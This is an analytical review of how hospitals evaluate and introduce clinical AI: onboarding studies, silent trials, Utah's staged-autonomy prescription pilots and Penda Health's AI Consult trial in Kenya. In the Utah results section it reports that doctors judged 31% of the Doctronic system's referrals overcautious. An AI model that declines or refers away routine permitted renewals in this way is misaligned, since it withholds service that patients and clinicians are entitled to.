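All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so nobody knows how they would have done if they had seen an early mistake. But a hospital gives its staff much the same start when it introduces a system by demonstrating its successes.

Training that shows the AI failing more often than it usually does can have the opposite effect. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) asked 234 people from Prolific to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI system that was right on eight of every ten reviews. Between two batches of ten, most participants did a "debugging" exercise in which they checked the AI's advice and its highlighted words on eight further reviews, then learned what it had got wrong. The AI was wrong on four of these eight, so the exercise made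 it look much worse than it was.

Participants' accuracy fell from 67% before the exercise to 63% after it. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer 30% of the time, down from 38%. They also kept slightly fewer of their own right answers when the AI was wrong, so they had not become better at spotting its mistakes. Only the fall in accuracy was statistically significant.

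Participants did not need a warning about the AI, because before the exercise they already thought it was right on only about six reviews in ten. He et al. suggest that seeing its weaknesses early made participants rely on it too little. Fatigue is another possible explanation, since the study took 51 minutes on average. A comparison group saw the same eight reviews as ordinary tasks, and its change in reliance did not differ significantly from that of the other participants.

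A short practice set with a realistic error rate would not solve this problem, because it would contain too few errors to show any pattern. A useful set has to contain more errors than normal, so the trainer should also tell clinicians how often the system is wrong in ordinary use. He and colleagues deliberately gave participants no such figure.

### Being told about limits

Describing a system's limits in words seems to have small effects. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) gave each of 418 British laypeople one of five introductions to an AI system that classifies skin lesions. The shortest had no examples. Three others showed confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or both. The fullest also showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could sharply change the prediction for the same lesion. Participants then rated how much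 they trusted each of 15 predictions.

The demonstration of the system's limits was the only introduction that clearly changed these ratings compared with giving no examples. But it significantly changed how well the ratings matched the system's performance in only about half of the analyses. It had no clear effect on participants' overall trust in the system once Ventura and colleagues accounted for how readily people trusted AI in general. Whether people saw confident or unconfident examples made no difference.

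Ventura and colleagues also found that trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. This is weak evidence about learning from experience, because participants never found out which predictions were correct.

They conclude that the cases people saw mattered far more than the introduction. Participants saw one of five sets of cases, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in how far trust ratings were from the system's performance, compared with about 3% for the introduction. Much of the 31% may be an artefact of differences in the system's accuracy between sets. If everyone gave every prediction 70% trust, people whose set contained 70% correct predictions would look perfectly calibrated and people whose set contained 50% would be 20 points out, even though nobody had reacted to anything. The set explained about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and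 the introduction about 5%.

### Radiologists who understood the system better

Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, tested onboarding for an AI system on its intended users. They recruited 20 doctors at seven Dutch medical centres, nearly all radiologists or radiology trainees, to look for lung nodules on CT scans. A tutorial used three scans to show an obvious cancer, nodules the system had missed and places it had wrongly marked as nodules. Half of the doctors also answered four questions about the system and received feedback on their answers. Each doctor then read seven scans, first alone and then with the system's advice.

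The tutorial raised participants' average score on a test of 11 yes-or-no questions about the system from 5.7, close to the 5.5 expected from guessing, to 8.6. Their average trust did not change significantly after the tutorial. The extra questions and feedback made no detectable difference to their understanding, trust or use of the advice.

All 20 doctors took a tutorial, so the experiment can't show whether knowing more about the system changed how they used it. The system's advice helped slightly, with correct follow-up plans rising from 94 of 140 readings before the doctors saw it to 100 afterward. But every scan came from a patient with lung cancer, so the experiment could hardly have shown the harm of accepting false alarms in healthy people.

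Trust did fall during the scan reading in one group of doctors, who could see features of each nodule, such as its size and outline, that were meant to explain the system's prediction. Some noticed that similar nodules received different predictions. Ewals and colleagues think the loss of trust may have been appropriate, because the model may really have been inconsistent. The doctors found this possible weakness by comparing cases, after a tutorial about the system's weaknesses had left their trust unchanged.

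Test scores did not rise further over the seven scans. Ewals and colleagues take this as evidence that onboarding is needed, but seven scans are too few to show that doctors can't learn from use. A hospital could still use a short test like this to check that staff have understood a tutorial, as long as it does not treat a pass as evidence that they will catch the system's errors.

### General AI training or local error patterns

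Hospitals can offer general AI literacy training, which covers how AI systems work and fail, more easily than product-specific training because one course suits every product. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation study, cites recent work suggesting that language models may give more help to doctors who have had this kind of training. But the benefit could come from doctors asking the model better questions, and doctors who do that may still accept its wrong answers.

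Qazi and colleagues (2026) found in a randomised trial that physicians with AI training still showed automation bias, although the training may have reduced it. To measure any reduction, researchers would have to show the same wrong advice to trained and untrained physicians. A doctor who has learned that language models sometimes invent facts still has to recognise an invented fact when she sees one, and she won't learn from a general course where a particular product tends to go wrong.

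Local error patterns have the best support of the three kinds of content, although the evidence comes from laypeople looking at road images and census records. Overall accuracy is still worth stating, especially to clinicians who won't learn the outcomes of their cases. It can help them decide whether to use a system at all, but not which of its answers to reject. The experiments also suggest that people should practise on cases where the system fails instead of only reading about them. Some of the crowd workers did not follow lessons they had written themselves, so a single session may not be enough. Outcome feedback on individual cases can reinforce the training, as can coaching during live use, which a network of Kenyan clinics tried.

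Teaching local patterns also requires enough data to identify them. One clinician's cases are too few, and a trainer who relied on them might teach noise. The maker may have enough cases from other hospitals, but those hospitals may have different patients and scanners. A hospital that wants lessons about its own patients has to collect their cases and outcomes before training anyone.

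## How does a trial period differ from routine use?

A hospital can run a silent trial, which hides the AI system's output from the people giving care, to collect these cases before any clinician relies on the system. If the results are good, the hospital may let a few clinicians use the system under supervision, then give everyone access with extra help for the first weeks, and finally withdraw that help. The table describes these four stages. Hospitals often merge or skip some, and the names vary.

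| Stage | Who sees the output | Can it affect care? | What evaluators measure | Who may change the tool | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Developers and evaluators | No | Accuracy on local patients, missing data, differences between patient groups | Developers, who then need new patients to test the changed version | Accuracy below an agreed level |
| Supervised or limited use | A few clinicians, or a reviewer who checks each output | Yes, usually after review | Errors, disagreements with reviewers, time taken | Developers, with the evaluators' approval | A serious error or too many disagreements |
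| Induction period | All the intended users | Yes | Use, overrides, complaints, how users' decisions change with practice | Developers, in response to users and with the hospital's agreement | Harm to patients, or users who keep ignoring good advice or accepting bad advice |
| Routine use | All users | Yes | Mostly logs and reported incidents | The maker, by issuing new versions | A serious incident or a poor audit, if anyone carries one out |

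In routine use, clinicians see the system's advice every day, but few people check it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire models at that stage.

### How a silent trial runs

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a trial of their model at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict whether an infant's swollen kidney would need surgery. From August to December 2020, doctors treated patients as usual without seeing the predictions. A separate research team ran the model on the images from each visit and later looked up which children the doctors had decided to operate on.

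The model had an AUC of 0.90 on past patients. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the silent trial of 523 kidneys, the model's AUC was 0.50, and it flagged every kidney at the chosen threshold.

The new patients were younger than the old ones and had more problems on the right side, but adjusting the model for age and side barely helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85. Kwong and colleagues then retrained the model and tested it on a second group of new patients, where it scored 0.91. They needed the second group because they had used the first to find and fix the fault.

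Clinicians would probably have noticed that the model flagged every kidney. But some children might have had unnecessary tests before then, and the clinicians might have continued to distrust the model after it was repaired.

### Length of stay at Great Ormond Street

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The model predicted whether a child with heart disease would stay for one to three days or for longer. It was right for 88% of 302 past cases, but for only 77.6% of 1,052 admissions during the silent trial, which covered the first six months of 2024.

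The share of wrong predictions nearly doubled, from 12% to 22%, although Rigny and colleagues call the two results consistent. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the 95% interval for accuracy in the silent trial is about 75% to 80%. The share of stays the model correctly identified fell from 79% to 70% for short stays and from 91% to 82% for long stays, so a different mix of short and long stays can't explain much of the drop in accuracy.

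The paper also reports that a model outperformed a panel of six clinicians. That comparison used 50 past patients and a different model from the one in the main silent trial, so it doesn't show that the deployed model would beat doctors on new patients.

This trial was easy to score because every child's discharge date showed whether the prediction had been right. Outcomes are much harder to get for a condition such as cancer.

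### Chest X-rays in Greater Manchester

In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial system silently across seven National Health Service (NHS) trusts. In June and July 2024, it processed 13,802 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested. The system can report 124 findings, and the trusts had to decide which should move an X-ray up the radiologists' reading queue.

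For each finding, the team compared how often it appeared in these X-rays and in older X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer. This let them estimate the effect of different choices before any clinician saw the system's output.

| Findings that give an X-ray priority | Cancers given priority | All referred X-rays given priority | X-rays given priority per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
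| 18 findings most strongly linked to cancer | 90.8% | 10.8% | 12 |
| 32 findings chosen after clinicians' review | 95.9% | 21.6% | 23 |
| All 41 findings initially rated high priority | 97.3% | 37.9% | 39 |

Clinicians chose the list of 32. Compared with the list of 18, it would give priority to about 1,500 more of the 13,802 X-rays to include seven more cancers. That may be worthwhile, but it makes each priority mark less informative for the radiologist.

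Bramley and colleagues did not check which of the 13,802 patients in the silent trial had cancer, because doing so would have taken too many resources. They assumed that 1%, or 138 people, had a cancer visible on the X-ray. Their sensitivity figures come entirely from the 1,282 older cases, and they included only cases in which the original radiologist had reported an abnormality. The figures therefore do not measure sensitivity to cancers that radiologists overlook.

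For the list of 32, Bramley and colleagues also report that 99.95% of patients without priority would be free of detectable lung cancer. At an assumed prevalence of 1%, that figure would be 99% even if the system never gave anyone priority. The team included staff from the system's maker and from the company whose platform it ran on, which is another reason to check the results against real outcomes.

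### How many patients a silent trial needs

The number of patients with the condition limits how precisely a trial can measure sensitivity. With n such patients and a sensitivity of p, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If p is 85% and n is 100, the margin is 7 percentage points. At a prevalence of 2%, a hospital has to include about 5,000 patients to find 100 with the condition. Halving the margin takes four times as many patients, or about 20,000. If children make up a fifth of the hospital's patients, it needs about 25,000 patients to get a 7-point margin for children alone.

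A trial needs far fewer patients when the condition is common. About a quarter of the kidneys in the first Toronto silent trial were obstructed, so a similar clinic would reach 100 cases after fewer than 400 kidneys. The Manchester trial probably included enough cancers too. Tracing 138 of them would have been enough to measure a sensitivity of 96% to within about 3 points.

### What silent trials measure and neglect

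*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) covers 75 articles published from 2015 to 2025, selected from 891 that the search identified. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUC, sensitivity and predictive values. Far fewer described checking the system's outputs against what was true of the patients in that setting, and the thoroughness of those checks varied widely. The studies also focused relatively little on the people who would use the system or how they would interact with it.

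McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, write that a silent trial can test data security, thresholds for action, the fit with clinicians' work and fairness to local patient groups, as well as accuracy. Their paper introduces Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration writing guidance for silent trials. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* adds stress tests, for example with images badly distorted by metal implants.

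McCradden, who leads CANAIRI and co-wrote the review, wants to require hospitals to run a silent trial before adopting an AI tool. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), she argues that a tool that works in one hospital may fail in another. The Toronto trial supports her argument, since a difference in file format alone made a good model useless.

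However, a full trial could be impractical for a small hospital. A hospital that sees five suitable patients a day would need nearly three years to reach 5,000. It would also have to pay someone to connect the system to its records and someone else to establish the outcomes. If the system is good, the hospital's patients would miss out on any benefit in the meantime.

A sensible rule would separate checking for gross failures from measuring sensitivity, which takes many more patients. Every hospital could run a short check for gross failures. The Toronto model had a specificity of 69% on past patients, and a model with that specificity would almost never flag 20 healthy kidneys in a row, so a few weeks of data would have exposed the fault. Hospitals could measure sensitivity together, as the seven Manchester trusts shared their evaluation. A rule that only required "a silent trial" would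 do less, because a hospital could comply by reporting an AUC without checking what happened to its patients.

### What a silent trial cannot show

Clinicians don't see the output in a silent trial, so the trial can't show how they would respond to it or whether patients would fare better. Suppose a sepsis alert flags 85 of 100 patients with sepsis in a silent trial. Clinicians had started treating 55 of the 85 before the alert fired, so it could have brought treatment forward for at most 30. If clinicians acted on half of those 30 alerts, 15 patients would get earlier treatment, and only some of them would do better as a result. Evaluators can find how many patients were flagged and how many were already being treated by comparing the times of alerts and orders, but they can only guess how many alerts clinicians would act on.

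At Great Ormond Street, Rigny and colleagues also built a tool that finds similar past patients, and they showed its results to intensive care clinicians for 25 cases. The clinicians rated its usefulness at 4.2 out of 10 on the day of admission and 4.4 two weeks later. A silent trial could have measured how similar the retrieved patients were, but not how useful clinicians found the results.

*AI as an intervention* therefore treats a silent trial as a step towards a prospective test of patient outcomes, ideally a randomised trial. But a silent trial may be the hospital's last chance to measure accuracy before clinicians start acting on the alerts. Once they do, treatment will prevent some of the predicted events, and the correct alerts that prompted it will look false in the records.

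### Learning curves in early live use

Researchers usually begin live testing with a small study. DECIDE-AI, a guideline published in 2022 by Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, lists what they should report from it. The guideline doesn't set a standard that the system has to meet. As well as the usual results, it asks for:

- how the researchers prepared users, and how much each group used the system
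- whether users kept to the intended way of using it
- how often users departed from its recommendations, and why
- errors, malfunctions and risks to patients
- any changes to the system during the study, with the reasons
- how easy the system was to use and, where relevant, users' learning curves

Without a learning curve, which shows how performance changes as users gain experience, a trial's average result can be misleading. Suppose clinicians accept 50% of wrong advice in their first 20 cases and 20% in their next 20. The average over-reliance rate is 35%, which underestimates the rate for beginners and overestimates it for experienced users.

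One clinician's learning curve would be mostly noise, because a system that is right 90% of the time makes only about two errors in each set of 20 cases. Thirty clinicians together would see about 60 errors per set, so a fall from 30 accepted errors to 12 would be clear. The record of changes matters here too, because if the developers improved the system halfway through, users may have made fewer mistakes without having learned anything.

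### Staged autonomy

A trial can also determine how much human review a system needs. Under staged autonomy, people review a system's work less as evidence of its safety accumulates. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose three levels: the system first only detects possible problems, then makes recommendations that humans review, and finally takes limited actions under continued supervision. The proposal is conceptual and does not specify how many cases a system should handle before moving up a level.

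Utah is trying the idea on real prescriptions. The state has agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions, as long as the company follows an agreed safety plan. Under the plan in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), patients prove their identity, photograph their pill bottle or an old label, and answer questions about their condition, side effects and other medicines. The system then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start or change a treatment, or handle controlled drugs.

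The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes a pilot for prescription renewals that has three phases. In phase one, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, a doctor reviews each renewal soon afterwards, and in phase three, a doctor reviews a random sample. In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended. The state refused, saying that doctors were still reviewing every renewal, but it can change or cancel the pilot if the system misses its safety benchmarks.

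Accounts of the number of reviews differ. Fortune (2026) reports that doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each medication category, and then a random 10%. But Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, describes phase one as the first 250 patients overall. With about 190 drugs on the list, that would mean only one or two patients per drug on average.

If doctors review 250 renewals in a class and find no unsafe ones, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/250, or 1.2%, on the rate of unsafe renewals. This is a loose limit for a service that may handle many thousands of prescriptions. A system that makes one unsafe renewal per 1,000 would make none in 250 cases about 78% of the time.

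### The Utah results so far

Doctors have not agreed with every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months:

- The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of these recommendations.
- In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals.
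- The system declined to renew in 28% of cases and referred them to a doctor. Doctors considered 31% of these referrals overcautious.

Before the pilot, Doctronic said its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. According to the agreement, this figure came from treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations, which is a different task. The pilot gives a better idea of how the system performs at renewals, although the sample was small and the company's own doctors did the reviewing.

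The 97% figure is biased upward because the second doctor looked only at renewals that the first had questioned. Her opinion could turn a disagreement into an approval but never the reverse. It would be fairer if she also reviewed some of the renewals that the first doctor had approved.

If doctors rejected 3% of renewals in a class of 250, the rule of three would no longer apply, and the 95% interval for the rejection rate would run from about 1.5% to 6%. Many of these rejections may involve little danger. In an early status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it knew of no serious safety incidents and that Doctronic had rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. It also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

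The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the licensing board, reports that doctors agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. This is encouraging, but the doctors may agree partly because they see the system's recommendation. A doctor who approves renewals without much checking would make the system look ready for less supervision. The state has started an independent evaluation, which could test for this by having some doctors decide before they see the recommendation or by including cases with known errors.

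Doctronic was still in phase one in October 2026, when a doctor had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Utah is also piloting Nolla Health's app, which prescribes acne creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a doctor will review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued and for the next 400 patients afterwards, then spot-check at least 10% each month. A hundred cases without an error would put an upper bound of 3% on the error rate, and 500 would lower it to 0.6%. But any of the next 400 patients who receives a wrong prescription may already be using it when the doctor finds the error.

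Spot-checks detect rare errors slowly. If doctors review a random 10% of prescriptions and recognise every error they see, the system will on average have made ten errors by the time they find the first. That average is the same whether the system errs once in 100 cases or once in 10,000. This may be acceptable for mild acne creams, but for heart drugs a larger sample or extra checks on the riskiest patients would be safer.

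### Why behaviour in a trial may not last

Clinicians may use a system more carefully during a trial than afterwards, because people tend to take more care when they know someone is watching. Doctronic's reviewers know that the state receives monthly figures on how often they agree with the system. The same doctors may check less closely once they have approved thousands of harmless renewals and the figures no longer attract attention.

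Volunteers are also unrepresentative of a whole department. Suppose 10 of a hospital's 40 doctors volunteer for a trial and respond to 80% of alerts. If the other 30 would respond to only 40%, the response rate will fall to 50% when everyone has the system, even if nobody's behaviour changes.

Trials often begin with easier cases too. Doctronic left injectable drugs off its list for safety and hopes to add some once the system has proved reliable. The earlier reviews won't have covered those drugs, so the company will need new reviews before it can reduce supervision of them. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, similarly warns that vendors may change a tool significantly after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

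Support during a trial can hide how much work a system takes. In Toronto, a research team ran the model for the doctors. In the version Kwong and colleagues designed for clinicians, the user has to select and upload two ultrasound images, which takes less than a minute but is easy to skip in a busy clinic. Trainers who answer questions and remind clinicians to open a tool have a similar effect, and clinicians may stop using the tool when the trainers leave.

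Behaviour can also change before a trial ends. Doctors' use of SHAKED, the emergency department system, more than halved in four weeks, so an average over the month would have overstated their use by the end. In other cases, a short trial may understate a tool's usefulness because clinicians are still slow with it or have not yet learned when it helps.

A hospital can test how much its results depend on support by first withdrawing trainers from a randomly chosen half of its units and continuing to measure the same things in all of them. If clinicians accept more wrong advice only in the units without trainers, the hospital should keep some of that support in routine use.

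## What did one clinic network's trial period in Kenya show?

Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, at first gave its clinicians an AI system called AI Consult and only some initial training. A month later, it began coaching them to act on the system's advice. AI Consult sends the notes from a visit to GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI, and shows the clinician the model's comments. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients of all ages after three years of training and a supervised internship.

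### Version 1: advice on request

In the tool's first version, launched in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to ask for advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reported use at about 60% of visits, possibly because it counted later months. Clinicians told interviewers that their confidence in the tool had grown with training and support from colleagues. But some asked for advice only when a case seemed difficult, so the tool could not catch mistakes in cases they thought were easy.

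Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases and scored the tool's advice from 1 (harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave 64 responses a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not score the remaining case because the notes had too little detail. It found no harmful advice in the 99 scored responses, so by the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful advice is about 3%.

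A larger review found a much higher rate. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The panel found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%) and rated 37 of these as major concerns. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, a sample of 99 would contain none only about three times in 10,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards. The panel also looked only at the longest type of response, which has more room for mistakes.

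Clinicians at least partly adopted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%), but followed only 22% of the advice that would have reduced a risk in their own notes. Taken at face value, these figures mean clinicians were more likely to follow the tool when it was wrong.

The comparison is less damning than it looks. When the researchers rechecked the major concerns, they found that most were omissions by the tool, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who then left her plan alone counted as adopting harmful advice, although she would have done the same without the tool. To follow beneficial advice, she had to change something. Clinicians made no changes prompted by the tool in 62% of visits. This inertia would raise the rate of adopting harmful advice and lower the rate of following beneficial advice, even if clinicians never judged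 the advice.

### Version 2: a traffic light

Penda redesigned the tool so that clinicians no longer had to ask. From January 2025, version 2 checked the notes in the background each time a clinician finished an important field, such as the history, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines. It returned one of three responses:

- Green, a tick, meant that the tool had found no concerns.
- Yellow, a ringing bell, meant a moderate concern, which the clinician could choose to read.
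- Red, a pop-up, meant a serious concern, which she had to acknowledge before continuing.

She could acknowledge a red alert and still keep her plan.

Penda had first tried running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had usually explained the plan and felt awkward about reversing it. Penda added the green tick because clinicians testing the tool kept waiting to see whether an alert was coming.

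From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study included 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it, who together saw nearly 40,000 patients. For the clinicians without it, the tool ran in shadow mode, generating the same kinds of alert but showing them to nobody. An induction period lasted until 28 February. Active deployment began on 1 March, and Penda then pressed clinicians to use the tool well.

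### The "left in red" rate

Penda tracked clinicians' responses with a single measure, the "left in red" rate, which is the share of visits in which the tool's last response on any part of the notes was red. If a clinician corrects the problem, the tool checks again and will probably return yellow or green, but the visit stays red if she acknowledges the alert and changes nothing. Clinicians in the comparison group didn't see the alerts, so their rate shows how often visits end in red when no alerts are shown.

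Korom and colleagues also measured how often visits "started red", meaning that the tool's first response on some part of the notes was red.

| | With AI Consult | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Left in red, start of the induction period | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Left in red, after active deployment began | fell to 20% | about 40% |
| Started red, start of the study | 45% | 45–50% |
| Started red, end of the study | 35% | 45–50% |

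Over the whole first month, the left-in-red rate was only slightly lower with the tool than without it. Penda reviewed the red alerts, found them generally sound and worried that clinicians were ignoring good advice. But Korom and colleagues point out that clinicians might have missed the alerts, closed them without reading them, or read them and disagreed, so a high rate did not show that they distrusted the tool.

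At least some clinicians did not see the alerts in time. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the tool had become slow because so many of them were using it at once. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so the advice came too late. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) adds that clinicians often ignored red alerts because they did not know how important the alerts were.

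### What clinicians changed in the tool

Penda used the induction period to get clinicians used to the tool and to adjust it. Penda collected complaints through online surveys and group discussions, and sent staff to observe clinicians at every clinic. Some alerts made no sense locally. Some flagged missing blood pressure readings in children, which Penda does not routinely take, and others called for tests that the clinics could not do.

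Penda rewrote GPT-4o's prompt (the written instructions sent with each set of notes) but did not retrain the model. It used worked examples in the prompt to define which problems deserved a red alert. It also rebuilt the software that sent the notes to the model, which brought the average response time below three seconds.

Clinicians clicked thumbs down on about 13% of the responses they rated in the first two weeks, and on 4% to 7% in later weeks. This suggests the changes helped, although clinicians rated only an eighth of all responses. Such ratings can also miss errors. Obong’o and colleagues report that 99.5% of ratings for version 1 were positive, but the physicians' panel found potentially harmful advice in about one in 13 of the visits it reviewed.

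### Coaching and peer comparison

From March, Penda chose a skilled user at each clinic as a "peer champion". The champions and branch managers explained what the tool did well and badly, and coached colleagues one on one. In training sessions, clinical leaders discussed real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert and improved the patient's care. They also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, so that the advice arrived before the patient left.

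Penda told each clinician who had the tool her left-in-red rate and which decile of her colleagues that put her in. Many were surprised by how they compared. Penda publicly recognised clinicians who used the tool well, and the champions gave feedback every week.

The left-in-red rate among clinicians with the tool then fell to about 20%. Most clinicians improved. Those at the 10th percentile already left few visits in red, and their rate fell from 20% to zero. At the 90th percentile, the rate rose again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had generally lost interest.

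Clinicians with the tool reduced the share of visits that ended red in two ways, by triggering fewer red alerts and by resolving more of those they got. In the comparison group, 45–50% of visits started red and about 40% ended red, so some alerts cleared as clinicians completed their notes. In the group with the tool, 35% of visits started red. If alerts had cleared at the same rate as in the comparison group, about 30% would have ended red, but only 20% did. So roughly half of the 20-point gap between the groups came from fewer initial alerts and half from clinicians acting on the alerts they got. This split is approximate because a visit that starts without a red alert can still end with one.

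Korom and colleagues interpret the fall in initial alerts as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out. Clinicians may also have learned to write notes in a way that triggered fewer alerts, which would lower the rate without helping patients. The study did not test these clinicians without the tool afterwards, so it is unclear whether they would have kept the new habits.

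The effect of coaching is also uncertain, because coaching began just after Penda had made the tool faster and changed its alerts, when clinicians had already had a month of practice. The comparison group's left-in-red rate stayed near 40%, so the tool had not simply become more lenient. But those clinicians saw no alerts and had no coaching or practice with the tool, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effect of coaching from the effects of alerts and practice. To isolate the effect of coaching, Penda could have coached only a randomly chosen half of the clinicians who had the tool.

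### Did clinicians make fewer mistakes?

To measure the quality of care, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits. They did not know which clinicians had used the tool or that the study was about AI. They scored the history, investigations, diagnosis and treatment each from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table shows the reduction in error rate with the tool, as a percentage of the comparison group's rate, with 95% intervals.

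| Kind of error | Induction period | Active deployment |
|---|---|---|
| History | 17% (5% to 27%) | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Investigations | 14% (3% to 24%) | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6% to 17%) | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3% to 11%) | 13% (7% to 18%) |

Penda assigned the tool at random, so the 16% reduction in diagnostic errors and the 13% reduction in treatment errors are fairly good evidence that clinicians' notes and recorded decisions improved. The evidence that the tool worked better after the induction period is weaker. For both diagnosis and treatment, the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, and chance could explain the difference. The reduction in investigation errors was slightly smaller in the second period.

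Treatment errors remained common even with the tool. Korom and colleagues calculate that it prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies that, by these physicians' standards, treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%.

The ratings of care were not very reliable. Two physicians scoring the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, even though they had trained with shared examples. They also judged visits only from the clinicians' notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end. Some care may therefore have looked better because clinicians described it more fully. Better notes can help the next clinician even when the treatment itself is no better.

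The tool also took time. The median time a clinician spent on a visit was 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 minutes without it.

OpenAI paid for the study, advised on the tool's development, selected the physicians who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI, and most of the others worked for Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much this involvement could have biased the error rates. The explanation of the results, such as the conclusion that active deployment was crucial, is more open to bias.

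### Safety reports and two deaths

Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven about patients in the group with the tool and five about patients in the comparison group. One patient in each group died.

The patient who died in the comparison group was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs, but it was in shadow mode, so the clinician could not see them. In the other group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during the induction period. The tool had recommended giving oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw this advice, because red alerts were not yet reliably visible and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them.

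Penda's reviewers judged that clinicians might have prevented both deaths if they had seen and followed the alerts. The first death shows a risk of hiding a system's output while testing it. The second shows that technical faults can be dangerous during an induction period, because a hospital may be relying on warnings that clinicians are not receiving.

The reviewers found no report in which the tool's advice had caused harm. In three cases, the tool failed to prevent a mistake, including the use of a medicine unsafe in early pregnancy. The reports are limited evidence of safety because staff file them when they notice a problem and suspect that care at Penda was involved. A patient who received a poor treatment on the tool's advice and recovered slowly might never appear in one.

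### The randomised trial

A trial to test whether the tool helped patients began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without version 2, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned the patients after three and 14 days. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided whether each reported problem counted as a treatment failure, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned visit to a hospital or a missed diagnosis.

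Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the direction of the result because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other.

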